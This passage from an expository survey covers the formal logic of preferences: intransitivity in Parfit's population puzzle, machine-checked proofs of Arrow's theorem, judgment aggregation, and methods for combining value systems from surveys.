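The judgements compare propositions, so they need a lifting. A⁺ counts as at least as good as A if, given A or A⁺, A⁺ is permitted. B is strictly better than A⁺ if, given A⁺ or B, B is permitted and A⁺ is forbidden. On the optimal reading, this is close to the EA lifting, because one A⁺-world has to be at least as good as every A-world.

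Parent and Benzmüller then asked whether the three judgements are consistent under various conditions on the ranking of worlds.

| Condition on the ranking of worlds | Optimal | Maximal | Lewis's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| acyclic | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| quasi-transitive | consistent | inconsistent in finite models | consistent |
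| interval order | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |
| transitive | inconsistent | inconsistent in finite models | inconsistent |
| transitive and total | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |

On the optimal reading, transitivity quickly leads to a contradiction. By the first judgement, some A⁺-world, p, is at least as good as every world with A or A⁺. By the third, some A-world is at least as good as every B-world. By transitivity, p is also at least as good as every B-world, so A⁺ is permitted given A⁺ or B, which contradicts the second judgement. The argument assumes only that A is at least as good as B, so people who consider A and B equally good face the same contradiction.

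### Three weaker conditions

Economists proposed acyclicity and quasi-transitivity as ways around Arrow's theorem. Acyclicity requires that no chain of strictly better worlds leads back to its start. Suppose each population corresponds to a single world. The second and third judgements give A⁺ ≺ B ≺ A. The first makes A⁺ at least as good as A, and if the two are equally good, these relations contain no cycle of strict betterness. The three-world model that Nitpick found has this structure. One of its worlds counts as both A and A⁺, which makes no sense for populations, but the judgements remain true if we make it an A⁺-world only.

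Quasi-transitivity requires strict betterness to be transitive but makes no such demand of equal goodness. With one world per population it doesn't help, because A⁺ ≺ B ≺ A gives A⁺ ≺ A and contradicts the first judgement. On the optimal reading, Nitpick found a model with four worlds. The following ranking of four worlds also works:

- There is one A-world (a), one A⁺-world (p) and two B-worlds (b₁ and b₂).
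- World a is better than b₁ and b₂, and equally good as p.
- World b₁ is equally good as p and as b₂.
- Worlds p and b₂ are incomparable.

Among the A⁺- and B-worlds, only b₁ is at least as good as all the others, so B counts as better than A⁺, even though neither B-world is better than the A⁺-world p. The judgement is true only because p and b₂ are incomparable, which has nothing to do with B's higher welfare or its equality. Under quasi-transitivity, a finite model can satisfy all the judgements only if some worlds are incomparable, since otherwise the optimal and maximal readings coincide and the judgements are inconsistent.

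On the maximal reading, quasi-transitivity leads to an infinite sequence of B-worlds, each better than the last. By the first judgement, there is an A⁺-world, p, such that no A-world or A⁺-world is better than p. By the second, p is not among the best worlds with A⁺ or B, so some B-world is better than p. By the third, no B-world is among the best worlds with A or B, so some other world with A or B is better than this B-world. By quasi-transitivity, that world is also better than p, so it cannot be an A-world. It must be another B-world, and the same step applies to it.

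Sledgehammer proved this inconsistency for models with up to seven worlds and timed out on larger ones. Parent and Benzmüller proved the general result by hand. They consider infinite models a questionable way to avoid the inconsistency, because on the maximal reading a condition with no best world makes everything obligatory. They nevertheless claim in their summary that quasi-transitivity works under every reading of "best", which is too strong given their result for finite models.

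An interval order allows for differences too small to notice. Each world has a range on a scale instead of a single point, and one world is better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's. Worlds with overlapping ranges are equally good. Formally, the ranking must be reflexive and satisfy the Ferrers condition: if w ⪯ v and u ⪯ t, then u ⪯ v or w ⪯ t.

If each population is one world, it is easy to see why this fails. If A's range is entirely above B's, and B's is entirely above A⁺'s, then A's is entirely above A⁺'s, so A⁺ cannot be at least as good as A. With several worlds per population, the proof on the optimal reading has four steps:

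1. Some A⁺-world, p, is at least as good as every world with A or A⁺, and some B-world, q, is at least as good as every world with A⁺ or B.
2. A⁺ is forbidden given A⁺ or B, so p is not at least as good as some B-world, x.
3. B is forbidden given A or B, so q is not at least as good as some A-world, y.
4. But y ⪯ p and x ⪯ q, so the Ferrers condition requires x ⪯ p or y ⪯ q, and steps 2 and 3 rule out both.

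*On Some Weakened Forms of Transitivity in the Logic of Conditional Obligation* (Parent, 2024) gives a more general explanation for the maximal reading. Acyclicity and quasi-transitivity add no new laws to the logic, so they cannot make consistent judgements inconsistent as long as infinite models are allowed. But the interval order condition adds the law that if a duty holds given "C₁ or C₂", it must also hold given C₁ alone or given C₂ alone.

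The failure of interval orders matters because small, unnoticeable differences, like those between the shopper's Christmas ornaments, are among the most familiar reasons to doubt transitivity. But such differences don't resolve Parfit's puzzle, in which B is supposed to be clearly better than A⁺, so a critic of transitivity needs some other reason to reject it there.

### Transitivity of what?

The philosopher Larry Temkin proposes rejecting the transitivity of "better than". Parent and Benzmüller present weaker forms of transitivity as a less extreme alternative. They distinguish the ranking of worlds from the ranking of populations defined from it, and weaken transitivity only for worlds.

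The ranking of populations, however, is intransitive in every model of the three judgements, because the judgements are that A⁺ is at least as good as A, A is better than B, and B is better than A⁺. No condition on worlds can change this. Parent and Benzmüller note that Temkin mostly had the ranking of populations in mind. Their models show that someone who agrees with him can still have a fairly orderly ranking of worlds, but anyone who wants a transitive ranking of populations has to reject one of the judgements.

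The proofs don't show which judgement to drop, or whether to drop transitivity instead. Parent and Benzmüller leave open whether their encoding makes the repugnant conclusion more or less persuasive. Michael Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* treats Parfit's argument as a proof and holds that we should revise the intuition against its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists eight kinds of response, including rejecting transitivity, revising the notion of a life worth living and accepting the conclusion.

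### Should "better than" be transitive?

Donald Davidson and John Broome regarded transitivity as part of what "better than" means. On this view, someone who accepts all three judgements has misunderstood the phrase or made a mistake about at least one population. Temkin and Stuart Rachels take the judgements as evidence that the relation is not transitive. Their position has some appeal. The first comparison seems to depend on whether extra lives do harm, the second on equality and total welfare, and the third on how good the best lives are. If the relevant considerations change from pair to pair, it is unclear why the results should fit into one ranking.

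The money pump argument also counts against intransitivity. Suppose A and A⁺ are equally good, as in the acyclic model. Someone with this ranking would swap A for A⁺ at no cost, pay a little to move to B, and pay again to return to A. According to work by Walter Bossert that Parent cites, avoiding such losses requires Suzumura consistency, which is stronger than acyclicity and rules out any cycle containing a strict preference. The argument is weaker for populations than for tradable goods such as stamps, since nobody trades populations.

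A single choice raises a more serious problem. In the acyclic model, A is the only population for which there is no better alternative, so it is the one to choose. A⁺ is equally good but forbidden, because B is better than A⁺. The philosopher Richard Bradley requires equally good options to be equally choiceworthy. His notion of "strong maximality" therefore counts an option as best only if nothing is better than it or than any option equally good as it. No population in this example meets this condition.

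With a small change, the argument also rules out acyclicity when each population is one world. *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* (Arrhenius 2022) makes the original people slightly better off when the others are added. For example, 10 billion people rise from a welfare of 100 to 101, and 10 trillion people with a welfare of 1 join them. Many would call this strictly better than A. Giving everyone a welfare of 2 then raises the average and total and removes the inequality, which again seems better. But most people would still prefer A to this last population. All three judgements are now strict, so they form a cycle.

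In such a cycle, every option is worse than some other. Arrhenius points out that if an act is right only when its outcome is at least as good as that of every alternative, then every available act is wrong. A defender of intransitivity may accept this as a genuine moral dilemma, or say that acts in such cases are neither right nor wrong. Arrhenius rejects the first reply because he thinks an adequate morality must always leave the agent at least one act that isn't wrong. He finds the second unsatisfactory because it gives no guidance.

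He also argues that the impossibility theorems of population ethics can be proved without assuming that "better than" is transitive. If he is right, giving up transitivity is a major loss and doesn't remove the conflict. That seems a good reason to keep transitivity and re-examine the three judgements, although the formal results so far don't show which one is mistaken.

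## Combining many people's rankings: Arrow's theorem as a machine-checked result

A group can end up with a cyclic ranking even if every member's own ranking is transitive. Suppose one of the four friends planning a holiday drops out, and the other three rank the options like this:

| Friend | Ranking, worst to best |
| --- | --- |
| Ana | city ≺ coast ≺ mountains |
| Ben | mountains ≺ city ≺ coast |
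| Cleo | coast ≺ mountains ≺ city |

Ana and Cleo prefer the mountains to the coast, Ben and Cleo prefer the city to the mountains, and Ana and Ben prefer the coast to the city. By majority vote, coast ≺ mountains ≺ city ≺ coast. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

Wherever the friends go, two of them would rather be somewhere else. Voting in rounds doesn't help, because the order of the rounds decides the result. If they first choose between the coast and the mountains and then put the winner against the city, they go to the city. If they start with the mountains and the city, they end up at the coast. Cycles are fairly rare in a group this small. Each friend can rank the three places in six ways without ties, which gives 216 combinations, and only 12 produce a cycle.

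### Arrow's conditions

Arrow's theorem covers every possible rule for combining rankings, not just majority voting. Nipkow, in *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, states it as follows. A profile P gives each person i a ranking P(i), which may contain ties but no gaps. A social welfare function F turns every profile into a group ranking F(P), which must also be transitive and total. Arrow's conditions on F are:

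- Unanimity: if everyone ranks b above a in P, then F(P) ranks b above a.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if everyone ranks a relative to b the same way in P and in P′, then F(P) and F(P′) also rank a relative to b the same way.
- No dictator: there is no person whose strict preferences the group ranking follows in every profile.

If there are at least three options and finitely many people, no F meets all three conditions.

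Independence is the least obvious of them. Suppose the friends give two points to each person's favourite and one to the runner-up. With the rankings above, every option gets three points. If Ben moves the city to the bottom of his list, the mountains get four points, the coast three and the city two. The mountains now beat the coast, although nobody has changed how they rank those two.

Rules like this one reward dishonesty. If Ben really likes the city least, he does better by pretending to prefer it to the mountains, because a three-way tie gives the coast a chance. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows more generally that a rule for picking a single winner is a dictatorship if at least three options can win and nobody can ever gain by misreporting a ranking. Nipkow derives this from Arrow's theorem. To compare a and b, he moves both to the top of everyone's ranking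 and checks which one wins. The resulting group ranking satisfies unanimity and independence.

### Why the conditions produce a dictator

Liang, in *A Formalization of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, uses a short proof that Ning Neil Yu published in 2012. Number the people and start with a profile in which everyone prefers a to b. Then let them switch to preferring b, one at a time. By unanimity, the group prefers a at the start and b at the end. Let n be the first person whose switch ends the group's strict preference for a. For any third option c, the group must prefer b to c whenever n does:

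1. Suppose everyone before n has the ranking a ≺ c ≺ b, while n and everyone after n have c ≺ b ≺ a. Only the people before n have switched to b, so the group still has b ≺ a. Everyone has c ≺ b, so the group does too. By transitivity, the group has c ≺ a.
2. Now take any profile in which n prefers b to c. Move a to the bottom for everyone before n, between c and b for n, and to the top for everyone after n. Leave everyone's ranking of b and c as it was.
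3. Everyone up to and including n now prefers b to a, so the group ranks b at least as high as a. Everyone ranks a and c as in step 1, so the group has c ≺ a. By transitivity, it has c ≺ b.
4. Moving a did not change how anyone ranks b and c. By independence, the group therefore had c ≺ b in the original profile as well.

Every pair of options has a pivotal person like n. If people switch one by one from preferring b to preferring c, the group must keep preferring b as long as n does, so the pivotal person for this sequence does not come before n. If they switch from c to b, the group must prefer b as soon as n does, so the pivotal person does not come after n. Applying both facts to all the pairs shows that the same person is pivotal for every pair and is therefore a dictator.

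The proof uses the transitivity of the group ranking twice. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) accordingly restates the theorem as saying that any rule that handles every profile and meets the three conditions violates transitivity for at least one profile. Majority voting is one such rule, and it violates transitivity for the profile in the friends' holiday example.

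### What a logic needs to state the theorem

The preference logic of Benzmüller and colleagues has a single betterness ordering. Their legal encoding attaches values to each party, as in Stability(Pierson), but it gives neither party a ranking of their own. To express unanimity, a logic needs at least an ordering for each person and another for the group. For the three friends, it could then contain

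(A ≺₁ B ∧ A ≺₂ B ∧ A ≺₃ B) → A ≺ B

where the numbers refer to people and the unmarked sign to the group.

A model of this logic describes one profile and one group ranking. That is not enough to express independence, which compares the group's rankings in different profiles. The absence of a dictator also concerns many profiles, since a person who gets her way in one profile may just have been in the majority. The logic therefore has to quantify over profiles to express these conditions.

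Arrow's theorem is straightforward to state in higher-order logic, because a profile is a function from people to rankings, the aggregation rule F is a function from profiles to rankings, and quantifiers can range over both kinds of function. Benzmüller and colleagues already work in Isabelle/HOL, so they could add people and profiles without changing software.

First-order logic, which quantifies only over individual things, can also express Arrow's conditions if profiles count as individual things. But it cannot express that the number of people is finite. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) describes how Umberto Grandi and Ulle Endriss dealt with this by restating the theorem as "Arrow's axioms have no finite models". The restriction to finite models is necessary because, as Peter Fishburn showed, an infinite society can meet all of Arrow's conditions.

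Arrow's theorem can be proved from weak assumptions, even if stating it takes an expressive language. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* shows that PRA, a very weak system of arithmetic, is enough to prove it. The theorem can be stated in arithmetic because, with finitely many people and options, numbers can encode the profiles and rules.

### Proofs in Isabelle and Lean

The theorem is a good candidate for machine checking because published proofs of it have often had gaps. According to *A Reexamination of Proof Approaches for the Impossibility Theorem* (2023), Julian Blau found minor mistakes in Arrow's own proof, and Arrow adjusted his conditions in response.

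Nipkow formalised two proofs by the economist John Geanakoplos. He found no errors in the first, but a step that Geanakoplos had asserted took about 20 lines to prove. The Isabelle version is 350 lines long, compared with a page and a half in English.

The other proof relies on the lemma that if each person ranks a against b in one profile the same way they rank a′ against b′ in another, the group must do so too. Geanakoplos's 2001 report did not cover pairs that overlap in certain ways. Nipkow wrote to him about this, and the version published in 2005 covers the case where the second pair is the first one reversed. It still omits other cases, such as coast against mountains in one profile and mountains against city in the other. A 2007 textbook chapter by Noam Nisan has a similar gap. The lemma is true in all these cases, so the theorem still holds, but several careful readers had missed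 these gaps.

A proof assistant does not check whether the formal statement is the intended one. In Nipkow's first formalisation, a ranking is a function that gives each option a number. Let uᵢ(a) and vᵢ(a) be the numbers that person i gives to a in two profiles, and U(a) and V(a) the group's numbers for a. In this notation, independence becomes:

if uᵢ(a) < uᵢ(b) ↔ vᵢ(a) < vᵢ(b) for every person i, then U(a) < U(b) ↔ V(a) < V(b)

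Nipkow calls this formula a direct formalisation of the condition in words, but it is stronger than that condition when rankings contain ties. Consider the rule "Follow Ana, and where she is indifferent, follow Ben". Suppose Ben prefers the mountains to the coast. The group then prefers the mountains if Ana is indifferent, and the coast if she prefers the coast. Ben is the only one who prefers the mountains in both profiles, so the formula requires the group to prefer the mountains in both or in neither, and the rule violates it. The condition in words allows the rule, because Ana ranks the two options differently in the two profiles.

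The formula is unchanged in the current source code, Nipkow's *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite* (2026). The discrepancy is harmless to the proof, because the two profiles also agree about ties wherever the proof uses independence. But as written, the checked theorem covers fewer rules than the usual one. Liang's definition avoids the problem by comparing the rankings in both directions, and Nipkow's second formalisation avoids it by excluding ties.

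Several people have since proved the theorem in Lean, a newer proof assistant. Souther (2021), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, announced a proof that he and Benjamin Davidson wrote over a summer. Bei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EconCSLib*, include one in a library of more than 1,300 theorems and lemmas that uses the same definition of a preference for voting, auctions and matching. They found AI tools very effective at filling in short proofs and repairing them after a definition changed. But the tools sometimes wrote statements that did not capture the intended idea, so a researcher who knows the field still has to check each statement.

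The shared definition requires every preference to be total, so combining betterness orderings that leave some pairs unranked, like those in the legal encoding, requires a different definition. *A full formal representation of Arrow's impossibility theorem* (Yamamoto, 2026) takes a step in this direction by allowing a broader range of preferences than economists usually count as rational.

### A modal logic for voting rules

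Some logicians have designed smaller languages for this subject. *Towards a Logic of Social Welfare* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2006) treats a voting rule as a model, a property of the rule as a formula, and a theorem such as Arrow's as a formula that follows from the axioms.

In the logic of Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2007), in *Reasoning about Judgment and Preference Aggregation*, a formula is true or false at a profile and a comparison, such as "coast ≺ mountains". The letter 1 is true if person 1 accepts the comparison, and σ is true if the group accepts it. One box, □, means "in every profile", and another, ■, means "for every comparison". Unanimity among three people is

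□■((1 ∧ 2 ∧ 3) → σ)

Independence needs a formula for each set of people who might accept the comparison. For persons 1 and 2, it is

□■((1 ∧ 2 ∧ ¬3 ∧ σ) → □((1 ∧ 2 ∧ ¬3) → σ))

The inner □ moves to another profile but keeps the comparison fixed, as independence requires. The language can express this without variables for profiles. But its formulas name each person, so a formula for three friends does not cover a group of four, and the number of formulas for independence doubles with each new person.

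### Searching the smallest case

Propositional logic has no quantifiers, but it can express Arrow's theorem for fixed numbers of voters and alternatives. Tang and Lin (2009), in *Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems*, showed that if the theorem holds in the smallest nontrivial case, it holds in all larger ones.

Suppose a rule for four options met unanimity and independence and had no dictator. We could turn it into a rule for three options by putting an extra option at the bottom of everyone's ranking, applying the original rule and deleting the extra option from the result. Tang and Lin prove that for at least one choice of extra option, the smaller rule also has no dictator. They reduce the number of people similarly, by making one person copy another's ranking. Any counterexample to Arrow's theorem would therefore yield one with two people and three options.

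If two people can each choose from six strict rankings, there are 36 possible profiles. A rule assigns one of six group rankings to each profile, so there are 6³⁶ possible rules, or about 10²⁸. Tang and Lin's program built rules one profile at a time and backtracked whenever a partial rule violated unanimity or independence, so it didn't have to list them all. In less than a second, it found that only the dictatorships of person 1 and person 2 meet both conditions. Tang and Lin also translated these conditions and non-dictatorship into propositional logic. A SAT solver, which searches for an assignment of "true" and "false" that satisfies a formula, confirmed that no rule meets all three.

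The case is small enough to work out mostly by hand. Under independence, the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the two people rank them, and under unanimity, the group follows them when they agree. They can disagree in two ways on each of the three pairs of options, which makes six possible disagreements and 2⁶ = 64 ways to resolve them. Two of these are the dictatorships, and by Arrow's theorem, each of the other 62 produces a cycle in some profile. For example, if Ben decides between the city and the mountains and Ana decides everything else, their rankings above give city ≺ coast ≺ mountains ≺ city.

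| Approach | How it represents a profile | What it covers | What checks the proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher-order logic | a function from people to rankings | any finite number of people | a proof assistant checks every step |
| Modal logic | a point where formulas are true or false | a fixed number of people and options | rules of derivation |
| Propositional logic | a block of true-or-false letters | two people and three options | a search program, plus an induction on paper |

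Small cases can also help people discover theorems. When Tang and Lin dropped unanimity and kept only independence, so few rules remained that they could inspect each one. They noticed a pattern and proved a new theorem that implies Arrow's.

### Voting on a conditional preference

Conditional value preferences add another difficulty, because people can disagree about the condition as well as the preference. Let E be "there is an epidemic" and A ≺ B be "health outweighs freedom". Three members of a health committee vote as follows.

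| Member | E | if E then A ≺ B | A ≺ B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts the condition E and the rule and rejects what follows from them. The outcome therefore depends on the voting procedure. The committee could vote only on E and the rule and deduce that health outweighs freedom, or it could vote directly on that conclusion and reach the opposite one.

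Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule meeting three conditions always produces complete and consistent judgements for the group. The rule must work for every combination of complete and consistent individual judgements. Its result must not depend on who casts which vote. Its verdict on each proposition must depend only on the votes on that proposition, in the same way for every proposition.

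For three people, the table is enough to prove it. Under these conditions, only the number of votes matters, and the committee has to accept either E, which has two votes, or "not E", which has one. If two votes are enough, the committee accepts E, the rule and "not A ≺ B", which cannot all be true. If the side with one vote wins instead, the committee accepts "not E" and rejects the rule. But an ordinary "if … then" is false only when its condition is true, so rejecting the rule implies E, which contradicts "not E".

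In the holiday cycle, too, each friend accepts a consistent set of statements such as "coast ≺ mountains", but the majority accepts a set that violates transitivity.

### Another reading of "if"

The last step of the proof depends on an odd feature of the material conditional. Under it, anyone who rejects "if there is an epidemic, health outweighs freedom" has to believe that there is an epidemic. In reality, people can reject this conditional without believing that there is an epidemic.

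Franz Dietrich therefore reads such rules as subjunctive, as in "if there *were* an epidemic, health would outweigh freedom". Accepting E and the rule still commits a person to A ≺ B, but rejecting the rule no longer commits her to anything about E. Dietrich shows that, for many sets of such propositions, a group can then reach consistent judgements by setting a separate vote threshold for each proposition.

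The majority verdict in the table is still contradictory on this reading, so the committee cannot decide all three statements by simple majority. Suppose it accepts E only if all three members do, and uses a majority for the rule and for A ≺ B. It then accepts the rule and rejects both E and A ≺ B, which is consistent. These thresholds never produce a contradiction, because if all three members accept E and two accept the rule, those two must also accept A ≺ B. In general, thresholds avoid this contradiction if those for E and the rule add up to at least the number of people plus the threshold for A ≺ B.

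The same thresholds would fail with the ordinary conditional. If two people voted like member 2 and one like member 3, the committee would reject both E and the rule.

The subjunctive reading seems right for value preferences whatever its effect on voting. Under this reading, though, the committee treats propositions unequally. The committee could instead require unanimity for the rule and a majority for E, or accept A ≺ B on a single vote and use majorities for the rest. All three choices are consistent but give different verdicts in this case, and there is no logical reason to prefer any of them.

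### Voting with several CP-nets

When options have many features, ranking every option is impractical for a group too. Greene, Rossi and colleagues point out in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (2016) that elections usually have many voters and few candidates, whereas a group of machines and people may have far more options than members. If each member has a CP-net, the group can vote on one feature at a time.

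Suppose the three friends order one dinner to share. Ana and Ben want fish and Cleo wants meat. With fish, Ana and Cleo prefer white wine and Ben prefers red. With meat, Cleo prefers red. If each votes for the wine in their favourite dinner, red wins with the votes of Ben and Cleo, and the three friends get fish with red wine. If they settle the main course first, Cleo can use the "fish" row of her table and vote for white, which then wins.

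This works only if the friends can agree on an order for the features. If Ana chose her wine by the food and Ben chose his food by the wine, neither feature could come first. Majority cycles can also return if a feature has three or more settings, but with two settings and an odd number of voters, each row of the group's table has a clear winner. The winning settings may also form an impossible combination, such as fish with a wine the restaurant doesn't have. Grandi and colleagues studied this problem in 2014.

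More seriously, the group can reject an option that everyone prefers. Suppose three neighbours vote on a playground, a bar and a car park. Each mildly likes two of them but strongly objects to the one next to her house. Every proposal passes two to one, although all three would rather have nothing built than everything. Unanimity fails because a CP-net cannot express that one strong objection outweighs two mild preferences, so "everything" and "nothing" are incomparable in each neighbour's net.

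### Ethical limits on the group's choice

Even a rule that combines preferences perfectly may choose something wrong if enough people want it. Greene and colleagues propose replacing aggregation with "fusion", in which ethical principles limit what the group can choose. Some principles would be hard constraints that exclude options altogether. Others would have priorities that depend on context, with a method for resolving conflicts. When an action's consequences are uncertain, the system would limit the probability of violating a principle.

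They ask whether a system could represent its principles as the preferences of an extra, imaginary voter. The other voters could outvote it, unless it were made a dictator in Arrow's sense on every choice between a permitted option and a forbidden one. This seems acceptable for a principle such as "do not kill", since the usual objection to a dictator is that one *person* always gets her way. But somebody has to choose the principles, and if the group votes on them, the original problem returns.

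The timing of the constraint also matters. Suppose five people use the points system from before. Three rank city ≺ coast ≺ mountains, and two rank mountains ≺ city ≺ coast. The coast gets seven points, the mountains six and the city two. If an ethical rule excludes the city after the count, they go to the coast. If it excludes the city before the vote, the mountains win by three to two. Independence would rule out this kind of discrepancy, so a designer who gives it up has to specify when the constraints apply.

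Rossi's slides, *Moral Preferences*, sketch a version with two CP-nets for each decision-maker, one for the moral ordering and one for ordinary preferences. The moral ordering has priority, and preferences apply only where they are consistent with it. The slides add a plausible condition for groups, that if one member adopts a more moral ranking, the group's choice should become more moral. To test this, we would need to rank the rankings themselves. Both works set out a research programme but give no algorithm and no proof that any rule meets the condition.

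### Ways out and what they cost

One way to avoid Arrow's theorem is to use a rule that doesn't have to give an answer for every profile. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) defines a rule on a set of "valid" profiles, and the theorem applies when all profiles are valid. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of people produces no cycle if the options lie on a line and each person likes them less the further they are from her favourite in either direction. Preferences about whether a lockdown should last two, four or six weeks may well fit this pattern.

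With three options, the condition holds exactly when there is an option that nobody ranks last. It fails in the holiday example because Ana ranks the city last, Ben the mountains and Cleo the coast. Of the 216 profiles for three people, 168 meet the condition, and majority voting still works in 36 of the other 48. The restriction is reasonable if people disagree along one dimension, but many value conflicts have several, and nobody can guarantee in advance that people's rankings will meet the condition.

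The group ranking could also leave some pairs unranked, which the preference logic already allows. The simplest such rule ranks b above a only if everyone does. It is transitive, meets unanimity and independence, and has no dictator. But a single objection prevents a comparison, and the three friends would get no ranking at all. More decisive rules give some people more power than others. John Weymark proved in 1984 that if gaps are allowed and Arrow's other conditions hold, there is always an "oligarchy", a group whose members decide the ranking when they agree and can each block a ranking they oppose. The oligarchy can range from a single dictator to everyone, as under the unanimity rule.

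The remaining way to avoid Arrow's result is to use more information. Arrow's conditions exclude any measure of how strongly people feel. This is true even in Nipkow's first formalisation, which uses numbers, because the independence condition depends only on which of two numbers is larger. Suppose instead that we can measure how well off each friend would be.

| Friend | Mountains | Coast | City |
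| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Cleo | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 18 | 14 |

The totals give a transitive ranking with the coast at the top. But if we double Cleo's numbers, her own ranking stays the same and the city wins with 24, so the result depends on measuring everyone's welfare in a common unit.

People's choices do not provide a common scale for comparing how strong different people's preferences are. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, used Lean to check the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which derives numerical utilities from one person's choices between lotteries. These utilities show how strong that person's preferences are relative to each other, but their zero and unit are arbitrary, so doubling all of Cleo's utilities would not change any of her choices.

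Some rules, such as choosing the option that is best for the worst-off person, only require us to know who is worse off than whom, not by how much. People often make such judgements about welfare, for instance when they give a seat to someone on crutches. But no ranking contains these judgements, and anyone who adds or averages people's scores has already made them.

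## Consensus value systems computed from surveys

AI researchers who want a machine to respect a group's values often start from numerical scores, and so assume that different people's scores are comparable. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) set out a formal model of this kind in *Value alignment*, which several later papers use.

### Values as graded preferences

The model describes the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A value belongs to a particular person and consists of her preferences between states. For each pair of states s and s′, a number from −1 to 1 measures how much she prefers s′ to s with respect to that value. For example, someone who values equality between women and men would give a positive number to a move from unequal pay to equal pay.

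Here a value is a ranking with degrees that assigns a number to every pair of states, whereas the preference logic treats a value as a set of worlds. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that their approach, which judges values by their consequences, ultimately requires values to be commensurable.

Finding a group's preference with respect to a whole set of values requires both value combination and stakeholder aggregation. We can combine each person's values first and then aggregate across people, or aggregate across people for each value first and then combine the values. Both orders give the same result if every step takes a plain average, but they may give different results with other functions.

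Suppose a town considers closing a street to cars. Ana lives on the street and would be safer but would have to park further away. Ben lives on the next street, which would get the diverted traffic and a new bus stop.

| | Safety | Convenience | Lower of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Ben | −0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.2 | |

The town averages scores across people and judges a plan by its lowest-scoring value. If it takes each person's lowest score first, Ana and Ben both get −0.4 and the plan fails. If it averages across people first, both values get 0.2 and the plan passes.

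Sierra and colleagues leave the choice of functions to future work. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) uses plain averages for both steps, which removes the conflict between the routes. But averaging also gives every value the same weight, so splitting a value in two increases its influence, as with the architect's "looks".

The model is mainly meant for judging norms. A norm changes the states that actions lead to, and its alignment with a value is the average preference for the state after each step over the state before it, across all possible paths. Sierra and colleagues tried this on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players get 6 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other player gets nothing. The norms were no tax, a flat tax of one third, and a progressive tax that takes 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9.

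For a player who wanted a small relative gap between the two totals, the progressive tax was best aligned with equality whenever one player always made the same move. The flat tax did no better than no tax, because taking a third from both players leaves their relative gap unchanged. Under another definition of "equality", which counted only the player's own gain, a player who always cooperated did best with no tax and worst with the progressive tax. How well a norm aligns with a value therefore depends heavily on the value's definition. In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) still saw no foundational computational model of human values, and proposed one based on social psychology.

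### The closest point to everyone

*Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) looks for the value system closest to all the individual ones. An individual's value system has four parts: a list of values, a list of options, a table of how far each option promotes each value, and a ranking or weighting of the values. The tables differ between people because people interpret values differently. At a funeral, for instance, wearing black shows respect in Western cultures, while some Asian cultures expect white. Everyone shares the same lists of values and options, so only the tables and the rankings or weightings need combining.

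For a single number, such as the weight of one value, the method chooses the consensus c that minimises

(w₁|x₁ − c|ᵖ + … + wₙ|xₙ − c|ᵖ)^(1/p)

where xᵢ is person i's number and wᵢ is her influence. The parameter p, which is at least 1, determines how much large disagreements count. For a table or a ranking, the sum also runs over all the entries.

Suppose three people with equal influence give a value the weights 0, 0.1 and 1.

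| p | Consensus | Sum of distances | Sum of squared distances | Largest distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.27 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| ∞ | 0.5 | 1.40 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

With p = 1, the consensus is the median, 0.1, because moving up from there would bring it closer to one person and further from two. With p = 2, it is the mean. Lera-Leri and colleagues prove that the consensus for p = 2 is always the mean, with each person weighted by her influence. As p grows without limit, only the largest distance matters, so the consensus lies halfway between the extremes and the influence weights no longer affect it.

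Following earlier work in social choice, Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian, because it minimises total disagreement, and p = ∞ egalitarian, because it minimises the largest individual disagreement. These labels need some care, because the distance between a consensus and someone's opinion is not a loss of welfare. The person at 1 may hardly care about the outcome, which would matter to a utilitarian. The median also ignores how far away she is, since it would still be 0.1 if she had answered 0.2. Adding a thousand people at 0.1 would leave the midpoint at 0.5, because it depends only on the two extreme answers.

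The choice of p also affects whether people have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the third person thinks the weight should be 0.6 but says 1. The median doesn't move, but the mean rises from 0.23 to 0.37 and the midpoint from 0.3 to 0.5, both closer to the 0.6 she wants.

### Dutch energy policy

In 2020, residents of the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân divided 100 points among six energy policy options and gave written reasons. The survey's designers found five common values in these reasons. Lera-Leri and colleagues then used a method by Siebert and colleagues to estimate how each of 795 participants ranked the five values. The method starts from a table of which values are relevant to which options, corrects the table using the participant's reasons, and adds up the participant's points for the options linked to each value. For example, a participant who gives 30, 40 and 10 points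 to the three options linked to leadership gets a leadership score of 80.

The following table shows the consensus position of each value, where 1 is the top of the ranking.

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
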